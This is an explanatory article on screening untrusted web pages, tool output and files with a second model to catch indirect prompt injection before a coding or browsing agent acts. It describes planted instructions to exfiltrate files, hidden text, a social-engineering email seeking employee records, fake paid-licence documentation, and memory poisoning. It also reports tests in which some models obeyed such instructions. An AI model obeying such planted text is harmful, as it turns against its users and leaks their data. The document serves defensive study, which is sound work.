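# Using a second model to screen untrusted content before an AI agent acts on it

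## What does it mean to screen content before an agent acts on it?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine, a browser or a command line (a "shell") and acting on the results. Strangers wrote much of the material these tools return. Screening means having a second model, the screening model, judge this material before the agent acts on it. Depending on the verdict, the agent continues, gets a warning or has to stop. Developers add this step because a web page can contain instructions as well as information, and language models can't reliably tell whose instructions they are reading.

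### The agent loop

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a Python program crashes on a Windows computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the programmer's request. The software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model continues the sequence with more tokens. The continuation is either a final answer or a request to use a tool. In this case, the model requests a tool to run the program and see the error.

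The surrounding software runs the program, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The output is an error message about missing time-zone data. The model requests a web search for that message, then requests one of the results, a forum thread, which the software also adds to the prompt. Someone in the thread recommends installing a package named tzdata, which supplies the missing data. The model issues a shell command to install it and runs the program again. This time the program works, and the model writes the programmer a short message, which ends the loop.

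Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to its user. A person is therefore unlikely to read everything the agent reads. Each new prompt also begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the forum thread stays in the model's context, which is all the text and images the model has when it produces its next step. The thread remains there long after the agent has opened it, at least until the software condenses a conversation that has grown too long.

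### One stream of text

The programmer sees the thread as reference material, but the useful reply in it is an instruction to install a package. The agent should follow that instruction, since it was looking for this kind of help. Suppose that in another reply, someone tells any AI agent reading the page to send the project's files to an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in untrusted content to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. Untrusted content is anything in the agent's context that a person other than the user or developer could have written. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsers that act for their users, and notes that it can appear in user reviews and third-party content embedded in a page, as well as on malicious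 sites.

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, in which an attacker types text into a web form and a database runs it as a command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this remedy does not carry over to language models, because inside them "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line of text telling it to approve the application. The model may obey because the recruiter's request and the applicant's line reach it as parts of the same sequence.

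Prompts do carry some labels. In Codex, each message in the initial prompt has a role, such as "developer" or "user", which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The model has learned to mostly follow these labels, but nothing guarantees that it will. It may follow the programmer's request over a stray instruction in a forum thread nearly every time and still occasionally follow the stray instruction.

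### What the second model does

A screen runs after the software has fetched the thread but before the agent's model takes its next step. The screening model reads the thread and produces a verdict, often a score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the screen flags the thread.

If the thread passes, the agent reads it and installs tzdata, and the programmer never notices the check. If the thread is flagged, what happens next depends on the product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose auto mode lets it work without asking permission for each step. A screen examines file contents, web pages, shell output and the responses of outside tools before they enter the agent's context. When something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the software adds a warning to treat the material as suspect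 and return to the user's request. A stricter product could withhold the thread, or pause and ask the programmer.

A warned agent still has the thread in its context and still makes the decision, so the warning's value depends on how the agent responds. Withholding the thread prevents it from steering the agent, but if the flag was a mistake, the programmer loses the fix, or at least waits while the agent looks for another.

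### How screening differs from other defences

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists automated scanning and blocking among several protections, including model training, sandboxing and user confirmations. These act at different points in the loop. Training changes the agent. Anthropic exposes its Claude models to injections in simulated web pages and rewards them for recognising and refusing the planted instructions. Ideally, an agent trained this way would ignore the rogue reply in the forum thread without help. Screening leaves the agent unchanged and adds a second model, which a company can update for new attacks without retraining the agent. However, the second model may have less context about the task. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that "AI firewalling", in which an intermediary classifies inputs as malicious or ordinary, usually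 misses fully developed attacks. It argues that detecting these attacks is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Developers can also mark the untrusted part of a prompt, for instance by putting tags around it. David C says this makes injection harder but, like training and detection, tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

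An action check examines what the agent proposes to do. In the running example, it would examine the command to install tzdata or the command to send the files away, regardless of what the thread contained. Claude Code has an action check as well as its screen. Limits on what the agent can reach don't depend on any model's judgment. Inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no network access, the files cannot leave even if the rogue reply gets past every other defense. David C wants designers to rely more on such fixed limits than on keeping bad content out. The same sandbox would also stop the agent from downloading tzdata until someone configured an exception, which is roughly why Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance.

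### Four measures

Claims about screens use a few rates that are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical test, a screen reads 10,000 pages, 100 of which contain an attack.

| | Screen flags the page | Screen passes the page | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Page carries an attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Page is harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the screen flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Some developers instead report the false-negative rate, the share of attacks it misses, which is 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless pages that the screen flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged pages that carry an attack, here 90 of 189, or about 48%. So even with a false positive rate of 1%, more than half of the pages a screen flags can be harmless, because harmless pages are so much more common. If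 only 10 of the 10,000 pages carried an attack, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 8%. A programmer whose agent stopped at every flag would soon learn to click past the flags. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but would usually lower recall too.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted, so it depends on both the screen and the agent. Suppose the agent alone would obey 20 of the 100 attacks in the table, a success rate of 20%. A screen that blocks everything it flags lets 10 attacks through, and if the agent obeys one in five of those, the rate drops to 2%. The real rate may be higher, because the attacks that get past a screen could be better disguised, and the agent might obey those more often.

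Anthropic's published figures for its browser agent show how the model and its safeguards combine. An automated attacker tried and combined known techniques, making 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards around the model, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. With the older safeguards, nearly all of the protection therefore came from the model itself, which the 7.6% figure alone would not have shown. The 1.4% figure doesn't measure the screen's recall either, because the improvements covered both the classifiers and what happens after they flag something.

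The company says that a rate of about 1% still represents meaningful risk. An attacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed than that rate suggests. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, 100 attempts would give about a three-in-four chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because an adaptive attacker learns from failures and revises later attempts based on how the defence responds.

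### Origins

According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, before it had a name. On 11 September, Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, could abandon a translation task and follow an instruction in the text it was translating. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. He hoped for a similar fix, in which instructions and data would enter the model separately. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available.

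People were already suggesting that a second model could detect prompt injection attacks. Willison immediately objected that the detector would also have to read the hostile text and could be fooled by it. Within the week, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he worried that every new version of a model might reopen holes that developers had closed. In *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (Willison, 2022), also published that week, he added that a filter would wrongly flag harmless pages that discuss prompt injection, including his own blog. His main objection was that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough for security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. He allowed that 95% might be enough for some applications, so the objection depends on what the agent can do.

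These early cases mostly involved people typing to a model, or to a bot that answered them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker leaves instructions where somebody else's model will retrieve them. They demonstrated it on their own test applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where they used local web pages to avoid exposing real users. They showed that the attack was possible but gave no success rates. They also saw a dilemma in filtering retrieved text. A model capable enough to recognise a disguised instruction might also follow it, while a simpler model that does not follow instructions might fail to recognise it.

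Two months later, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*, Willison (2023) proposed another way to use two models. A "privileged" model takes the user's requests and controls the tools. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content. Ordinary software between them gives the privileged model only a placeholder name for whatever the quarantined model has read or written. The one exception is an answer from a fixed set of categories, which the software may pass on after checking that it belongs to the set.

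A screening model's verdict fits that exception, but the forum thread does not. With a screen, the agent still reads the thread, which Willison's design forbids. His design is therefore safer but much harder to use, since a coding agent needs to read the advice about tzdata. Willison called his solution "pretty bad", and in 2025 he noted that researchers at Google DeepMind had found a flaw in it and published a more developed system, CaMeL.

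Model-based checks have spread regardless. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Willison wrote that he was still unconvinced by AI-based protections because they do not behave the same way every time. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that new sessions on most of the product's plans would start in that mode from 14 August. Anthropic's Cat Wu had told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" and that the company would publish evaluations in the following weeks.

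## Which threats in retrieved content can a screening model detect?

A screening model usually checks a single web page, search result or file. Some attacks leave clear evidence in that material. For example, a forum reply that orders any AI agent to send files to an outside address is suspicious whatever the agent's task. Other attacks use false text that would be unremarkable if it were true, so a screening model may find nothing wrong even after repeated checks. The table sorts the main threats by the evidence they leave.

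| Threat | Can a screen tell from the item alone? | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Open commands to the agent | Usually | The user's request, in borderline cases |
| Commands hidden from human readers | Often not, if it gets only the extracted text | The page's code, or the page as a browser displays it |
| Persuasive text that looks like ordinary business | Rarely | Facts about the user's colleagues, projects and permissions |
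| Links that lead to harm | Sometimes | The final destination and the exact address the agent will request |
| Harmful or weak code | Only if the harm is in the lines shown | The packages it installs and the program it will join |
| False statements | Rarely | An independent source |
| Content that is harmful only in combination or later | No | Whatever else the agent has read or will remember |

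### Commands addressed to the agent

Open commands are the easiest threat to detect. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected 15,387 planted instructions from the public web and found that 99% were attempts to replace the model's current task with another. The collection is repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of it. A screening model doesn't need much understanding to recognise a sentence that appears, with small changes, on thousands of pages.

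The harder part is to avoid flagging harmless pages. Google searched the web for common injection phrases and found that most matches were harmless, such as research papers and security articles that quote attacks (*AI threats in the wild*, 2026). Khodayari and colleagues found that fewer than half of their matches in the main web archive they searched were real injections. *Fooling AI Agents*, an article by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, opens with a note telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational. A crude screen could flag both the note and the attacks the article quotes. Willison foresaw this problem for his own blog in 2022.

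A screening model normally sees the text around a command, which usually shows whether the command is a quotation. It may not see the user's request, which sometimes determines whether the command is an intrusion. In a test described in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), three Claude models running in Claude Code came across directions in a website's responses. They did not act on the directions by default, but they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions. A screening model that never sees the user's message can't distinguish an intrusion from directions the user asked the agent to follow.

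Some commands in retrieved content are not attacks. Google found that some site owners ask AI summarisers to add useful context for readers, and it counts this as benign. Other site owners forbid the reuse of their writing, or try to expose bots by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. A screening model can detect all of these, but the developer has to decide which ones it should flag.

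### Commands that people can't see

About 87% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were invisible to a person viewing the page. Most were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in the page's code and the HTTP headers, which are technical information the server sends with each page. Others were on the page but too small to read, the same colour as the background, or behind something else. Concealment can help a screening model detect an instruction, because one that only machines can read is more suspicious than one in plain view. Khodayari and colleagues suggest using invisibility as a warning sign.

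Screening models often can't tell which text was hidden from human readers, because many agents use software that removes a page's layout and keeps only the words. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) tested this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six planted instructions, all but one of them concealed. The extraction software dropped two and passed on the other four as ordinary page text. Saxton's AI system received the £52 subscription price that a person would see and, a few lines further down, an instruction to tell him the subscription was free.

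Khodayari and colleagues measured how much this matters by asking 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different planted instruction and supplied in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's original code, and 0.2% with the raw server response. The last two figures are low partly because the longer formats overflowed some models' contexts, and more than a fifth of the runs failed. The fourth format, a structured snapshot of the displayed page, gives better evidence because only 3.5% of runs failed, and its rate was also 1.1%. The experiment tested models writing summaries, but a screening model that reads plain text loses the same clues.

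Hidden text is not always a command. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes two AI assistants that received an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that was in the file but invisible on the page. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth question anyway. In the extracted text, that question would look to a screening model like any other on the quiz. Only a comparison with the printed page would show that someone had added it.

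A screening model also cannot rely on injections being hidden. In Unit 42's data, plain visible text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%. Khodayari and colleagues found a far smaller share, probably because the two groups collected their examples differently.

### How common planted commands are on the web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and reviewed the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight pages per million. These pages came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample. The rest of the instructions they collected came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet.

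More than half of the instructions in the full collection were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Another 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a job applicant. Only 157 were meant to trigger a destructive command, and only 13 to obtain secret information. In the Common Crawl portion, site owners had planted about 81% of the instructions themselves. Less than 2% came from comments and other user contributions, like the rogue reply in the forum thread. Of the affected pages for which an older copy existed, about two-thirds already contained an instruction a year earlier.

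Google searched the same archive for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each match was out of place on the page, and then had people review the results. Most were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search-engine promotion or attempts to keep AI away. Google also found a few attempts at data theft and several commands to delete a user's files, nearly all of them unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the number of additional pages is unknown.

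Andrews looked only at HTTP headers, in 217 million responses from the September 2026 Common Crawl. She works for Signals Corps, which sells a security platform for AI agents, but she found few injection attempts. Of the 7,959 sites that addressed AI systems in their headers, 7,271 only pointed them to another resource, such as a site guide written for language models. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, of which 22 were pranks. Signals Corps later read these guides on 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts.

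Khodayari and colleagues counted far more header injections (7,887). They treated every phrase match in a header as a genuine injection, included copyright notices and bot traps, and counted each page separately, so one site owner could account for hundreds of injections.

Of the injections Unit 42 found, 14.2% aimed to destroy data and 9.5% aimed to get past AI content moderation. It doesn't report totals, so the percentages don't show how many such pages there are. One page, an advertisement for supposed military glasses, contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked against a real review system. It is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that detect such pages.

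The low counts make false alarms a serious problem. Suppose an agent read random pages from the archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, and a model with a 1% false positive rate screened each page first. For every million pages, the model would flag about 10,000 harmless ones and at most eight with a planted instruction, most of which would be pranks or notices. However, agents don't read pages at random, and an attacker can make a page rank higher in search results for questions that agents are likely to ask.

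The counts are also lower bounds. Common Crawl omits pages behind a login, including most social media. It would also miss planted text that a site shows only to AI agents, and some sites could already do this. Andrews found 139 sites that reported in a header whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the archive's crawler as one. A screen that fetches its own copy of a page might therefore receive a different version from the agent's.

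### Text that looks like ordinary business

All of these searches started from phrases known from earlier attacks, so the counts would miss any attack without them. OpenAI argued in March 2026 that the most effective attacks increasingly lack such phrases. Early injections could be as simple as a direct instruction to AI agents added to a Wikipedia article. As models became better at ignoring these instructions, attackers turned to social engineering, which manipulates people through plausible stories.

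OpenAI's example is an email that outside security researchers reported to the company in 2025. It is written as a colleague's follow-up to a restructuring meeting and lists a few tasks. Most are routine, such as finalising job descriptions, but one is to find an employee's name and address. The email also says that the recipient's AI assistant has authority to retrieve employee records and should submit the details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might be relevant to their new-employee process.

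That 50% measures how often the attack succeeded against the agent, not how often a screen missed the email. OpenAI gives no figure for its claim that screens usually miss such attacks, but the claim is plausible because the email's wording would be the same whether it was an attack or an ordinary request from a colleague. To tell which it is, a screen would need to know whether the meeting took place, whether the company has a compliance system at that address, and whether the assistant is allowed to send employee data to it. A screen placed between the agent and the outside world usually can't look up these facts, which is why OpenAI compares its task to detecting a lie. OpenAI concludes that designers should assume some deception will succeed and limit the damage, as a company limits the refunds that a customer-service worker can issue.

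The argument is strongest against a screen that sees only the email. A screen with access to the user's calendar and a list of approved company systems could check some of the claims. Even without that access, it could notice that the email explains what the recipient's AI assistant is authorised to do, which few people do when writing to a colleague. That might be a useful warning sign for now, but it will become less useful if people start regularly addressing each other's assistants in emails, as thousands of websites already include text addressed to AI assistants.

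A defender of screening can also reply that most attacks are much cruder than this email. If 54 templates cover 95% of known cases, a lightweight screen that recognises them is worth having, and Khodayari and colleagues recommend starting with one. Developers can also update a screen quickly. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that developers can fix them before anyone exploits them. Each attack it finds could also serve as a training example for a screen. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise treats injection as a problem that needs continuing work.

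This reply works for the crude attacks that make up the majority, but it only partly answers OpenAI. The 95% figure comes from attacks collected by searching for known phrases, so they were bound to be recognisable. Attacks on a popular product may also have different aims from those scattered across the web. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to extract private information from a conversation, which was the aim of almost none of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. An update also helps only when the next attack resembles the last one, and an attacker can write a new story about a company's procedures for every target.

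Unit 42 classifies 85.2% of the methods in its data as social engineering, but that category includes crude claims of authority that a screen can easily recognise, such as announcing that the model is now in "developer mode". The figure is therefore weaker support for OpenAI's view than it appears.

### Links and code

Links are hard to judge by their appearance. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a link to a reputable site can redirect the agent to a different site. An attacker can also persuade an agent to add the user's email address to the end of a link, so that the attacker's server records it as soon as the agent opens the link, even if only to load an image. This harmful URL may not exist when the screening model reads the page, because the agent composes it afterwards.

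OpenAI therefore checks the exact address just before the agent opens it. The company keeps an index of public web addresses, built without access to anyone's conversations. An address in the index is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, so the agent may open it. Otherwise the agent has to try another source, or the user gets a warning. OpenAI rejected a simple list of approved sites partly because it would cause frequent false alarms. The company notes that its check does not establish that a page is truthful or free of planted instructions.

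Threats in code vary more in how easily a screen can detect them. A command that would erase a computer's files is easy to recognize, and both Google and Unit 42 found such commands on real pages. The advice to install tzdata is harder to assess because the command contains only the package's name. If someone had published a malicious package under a similar name, the danger would be in files that the screen hasn't read. Insecure code, such as a login form that stores passwords without protection, may work and contain nothing addressed to an agent. A screen could spot an obvious flaw, but whether the code is safe can depend on the program the agent adds it to.

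### False statements

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns that combined false claims with hidden commands. Zscaler sells a product that detects pages used in such attacks. The first campaign used fake documentation for a Python code library, filled with keywords to rank high in search results. According to the page, a particular error could be fixed only by buying a $3 licence key. The offer appeared in text visible to human visitors, in hidden text, and in structured data meant for search engines.

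Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit and no real money. Two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models paid, all four of which are now older models. There is no sign that the page had earned anything from real agents. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none was for the small sum the page requested. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits.

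A screen might well have caught the hidden text. But plenty of genuine software requires a paid key, so to check the claim that this library did, a screen would have to consult something other than the page, such as the official index of Python packages.

The second campaign shows that seeing the real site can help a model detect a fake. The fake site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told AI systems to treat it as the official address. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites were trustworthy. None accepted the fake when the genuine DeBank site was among the material. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared with other sources but without the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Most models rejected it even when it appeared alone, so the page must have contained some clues. A screen that receives one page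 at a time would likewise have no genuine site for comparison.

### Content that becomes harmful later

Some material is harmless until the agent combines it with something else. Unit 42 found pages that split a single command across several elements, so a filter checking each element separately would miss it, but a model reading the whole page would see it. Other pages assembled the command only after loading. A screen can catch both kinds of attack if it reads exactly what the agent will read.

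Threats that combine content from several sources are harder to detect. One page might recommend attaching a project's settings file to any bug report, and another might give an address for bug reports. Each is normal advice. If the settings file contains passwords and the address belongs to an attacker, an agent that follows both will send the attacker the passwords. A screen that judges each page separately would have no reason to flag either. One that kept track of everything the agent had read would still need to know what was in the file to detect the threat.

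The delay can also be much longer than a single task, because some agents store information for later use. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from Forcepoint, another security company, in which an agent saves hidden text from a web page as a fact. Weeks later, the agent retrieves the "fact" during an unrelated task and trusts it. By then the original page is no longer in the agent's context, and a screen that checks only new web content would not check the stored text. The software would have to record where each memory came from and screen it again on retrieval to catch it. Even then, a false statement would be as hard to recognise as it was on the original page.

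## How does a screening model reach its verdict?

Suppose a search returns the forum thread about the Windows crash, with the useful reply about tzdata and the rogue reply telling AI agents to send files away. Developers have published five main ways to screen the thread. A trained classifier gives the text a score. A general-purpose language model can compare the text with a written policy. A probe checks the internal state of the agent's own model for signs of a planted instruction. A test reader is a disposable model that reads the thread first, while software monitors whether the text diverts it. Extraction passes on only the data that the task needs, without judging whether the thread is hostile.

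### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier takes a text x and returns a score s(x) between 0 and 1. The screen flags x if s(x) is at least the threshold t. Inside the classifier, a neural network produces two raw numbers, b for "benign" and m for "malicious", and a standard formula converts them into the score:

s(x) = e^m / (e^m + e^b)

If the two numbers are equal, the score is 0.5. Developers train the network on labeled texts, adjusting its parameters until attacks score high and harmless texts score low.

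Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a typical small classifier, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, while the models that run agents usually have billions. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the training data mix harmless web text and ordinary prompts with known injections and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). Meta added synthetic injections and attacks that its testers had used against earlier versions. In the examples in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt command to disregard earlier instructions scores 1.000. Meta's sample code picks the label with the larger raw number, which is equivalent to setting t at 0.5.

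Meta also added a training penalty for extreme confidence on harmless examples, on top of the usual penalty for wrong labels. It adapted this from a method that gives each text an "energy", −log(e^m + e^b), which is strongly negative when either raw number, m or b, is large. Penalising strongly negative energy on harmless prompts discourages the network from memorising the particular harmless texts in its training data. Meta credits this change with raising recall from 21.2% to 97.5% at a 1% false positive rate. That test used jailbreaks in English, so it is weak evidence of how well the model detects instructions planted in web pages.

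Prompt Guard 2 deliberately targets only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The previous version had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. If the rogue reply in the forum thread politely asked AI agents to attach the project's files, it might not count as an attack under this definition.

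The classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. On an A100, a data-centre chip, the larger version takes about 92 milliseconds per segment and the smaller takes 19. Splitting makes false alarms more likely if one flagged segment is enough to flag the whole text. A harmless 10,000-token thread makes 20 segments, so with a 1% false positive rate per segment and independent errors, it has a 1 − 0.99^20, or roughly 18%, chance of being flagged. A developer who screens long pages therefore needs a higher threshold for flagging than one who screens short prompts.

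BrowseSafe, from the AI search company Perplexity, is a much larger trained classifier (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, *BrowseSafe*, 2025). It is an existing open language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained further on labelled pages. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, which keeps its median response time under a second. It splits long pages into parts, checks each part separately, and flags the whole page if any part looks malicious, so it could miss a command spread across distant parts.

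The researchers put most of their work into the training data. They studied 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from a browser agent with millions of users to learn what real pages contain. They then took text from real websites, removed identifying details and wrapped the text in one of eight styles of HTML. They added an attack to some pages, either by placing it in a part that browsers don't display or by having a language model rewrite a visible passage to include it. Attacks in rewritten passages matched the page's subject and often used a web address resembling the site's own. Of the resulting 14,719 pages, 11,039 were for training and the rest for testing.

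Every page could also contain distractors, which are harmless features that resemble places where an attack might be hidden, such as code comments, hidden form fields and invisible text for accessibility software. If only the malicious pages had these features, the classifier could learn that a hidden form field means an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that without difficult harmless examples, their models just memorised the vocabulary of attacks. Distractors also lowered the average accuracy of more than 20 existing models, from 90.2% on pages without distractors to 81.2% on pages with three. These figures weight harmless and malicious pages equally.

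The researchers also retrained the classifier with some categories missing, to test what it had learned. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.905 in the ordinary test and 0.935 on websites absent from its training data. It scored 0.863 on new types of attack but only 0.788 on attacks in new places on the page. The classifier had apparently learned where attacks tend to be as well as what they contain, so an attacker who finds a new place has an advantage.

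A score lets a developer choose how strict the screen is. Zhang and colleagues set theirs to flag 1% of harmless pages, and suggest that products that recover easily from false alarms could allow 5% or even 10% to catch more attacks. They also propose sending borderline pages to a slower reasoning model. A classifier gives no explanation beyond the score, so a programmer whose thread scored 0.93 would not learn which sentence caused it.

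### Over-defence

A classifier can score well in tests by learning which words attackers use, but it will then flag harmless text that contains them. Li and Liu (2024) call this failure over-defence in *InjecGuard*. In one of their examples, someone asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code. A widely used open classifier from ProtectAI focused almost entirely on the word "ignore" and labelled the question an injection, although coding agents routinely read sentences like it.

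Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure the problem. They ranked words by how often they appeared in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts. For each word w, they calculated

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is its rank in the harmless collection and R_m its rank among the attacks. If a word ranked 2,000th in harmless text and 50th in attacks, the difference would be 1,950, which would make it a likely trigger word. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed words that seemed irrelevant, and three people with security expertise rated the rest. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words, and the researchers checked these by hand. The final set has 339 sentences, with 113 each containing one, two and three trigger words.

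Every test sentence is harmless, so every flag is a false alarm. The four open-source classifiers that Li and Liu tested were all less than 60% accurate, so each flagged more than 40% of the sentences, compared with the 50% that a coin toss would flag.

The researchers' remedy starts by training a classifier in the usual way, on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 attacks. They then feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token that the classifier flags reveals a bias. GPT-4o-mini writes 1,000 harmless sentences around the flagged tokens, and the researchers add these to the training data. The resulting classifier, InjecGuard, averaged over 83% accuracy across ordinary harmless text, attacks and NotInject. NotInject may make the remedy look better than it would on real web pages, because the added training sentences, though not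 taken from NotInject, are very similar to it. The same language model wrote both sets, with one, two or three trigger words in each sentence.

Newer models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the worst of its comparison models, Granite, flagged 1.77% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the former and 3.54% of the latter, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged nothing. A perfect score doesn't show that a model can detect attacks, though, since a model that never flagged anything would also get one. NotInject also consists of single sentences that use suspicious words innocently. A security article that quotes whole attacks, like the one from Unit 42, is a harder case.

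### General models with a written policy

A developer without labelled examples can describe the problem to a general language model. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary commercial models this way. The software gives the model a piece of tool output and asks whether it contains an injected prompt. If the answer is yes, it asks the model to copy out the injected part. The copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the software searches for the same words in the same order, allowing any characters between them, and deletes the match. The agent then receives the rest. In the forum thread, this would remove the rogue reply and keep the advice about tzdata. A system that only blocks whole items can't do that.

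PromptArmor reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated tasks such as banking and email while reading planted instructions. GPT-4.1, used as the screening model, missed 0.13% of the contaminated tool outputs and flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. An undefended agent using the same model followed the attacks about 55% of the time. A model can therefore recognise attacks that it would otherwise obey, at least when it is told to look for them and the attacks are familiar.

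The wording of the question matters a lot for weaker models. GPT-3.5 couldn't interpret the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of the contaminated outputs. When Shi and colleagues added a definition, it missed 16% but flagged 11% of the clean outputs, up from almost none. Model size also affects accuracy. The smallest model they tried, Qwen3-0.6B, flagged 63% of the clean outputs when it answered immediately and missed 76% of the contaminated ones when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors with or without reasoning.

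OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are trained to apply written rules. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier never sees the policy behind its training labels and has to infer it from the examples. A gpt-oss-safeguard model receives the policy and the content together, reasons in writing, and returns a label, so a developer can change the rules by editing a document instead of retraining a model. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

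OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short examples of borderline cases. The best length seems to be 400 to 600 tokens. For the coding agent, the criteria might forbid text that directs an AI agent to send data elsewhere, while allowing installation advice for human readers and quotations of attacks in security articles. The policy could also specify whether to flag a site owner's notice asking AI systems not to reuse the text. The guide uses spam as its main example, so developers would have to write and test their own policy for prompt injection.

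The screening model's answer can be a bare 0 or 1, or it can name the rule and give a short reason. The reason can help a developer find a badly worded rule, but it isn't a reliable record of how the model decided. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that these models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they received.

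That technical report also has a worrying result for screening hostile text. The recommended set-up puts the policy in the system message and the content to check in the user message. OpenAI tested chats in which a user message tries to make the model output something the system message forbids. The smaller safeguard model followed the system message 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model OpenAI built it from. The equivalent figures for the larger safeguard model were 73% and 78%. These were not classification tests, so the rates for screening could be quite different.

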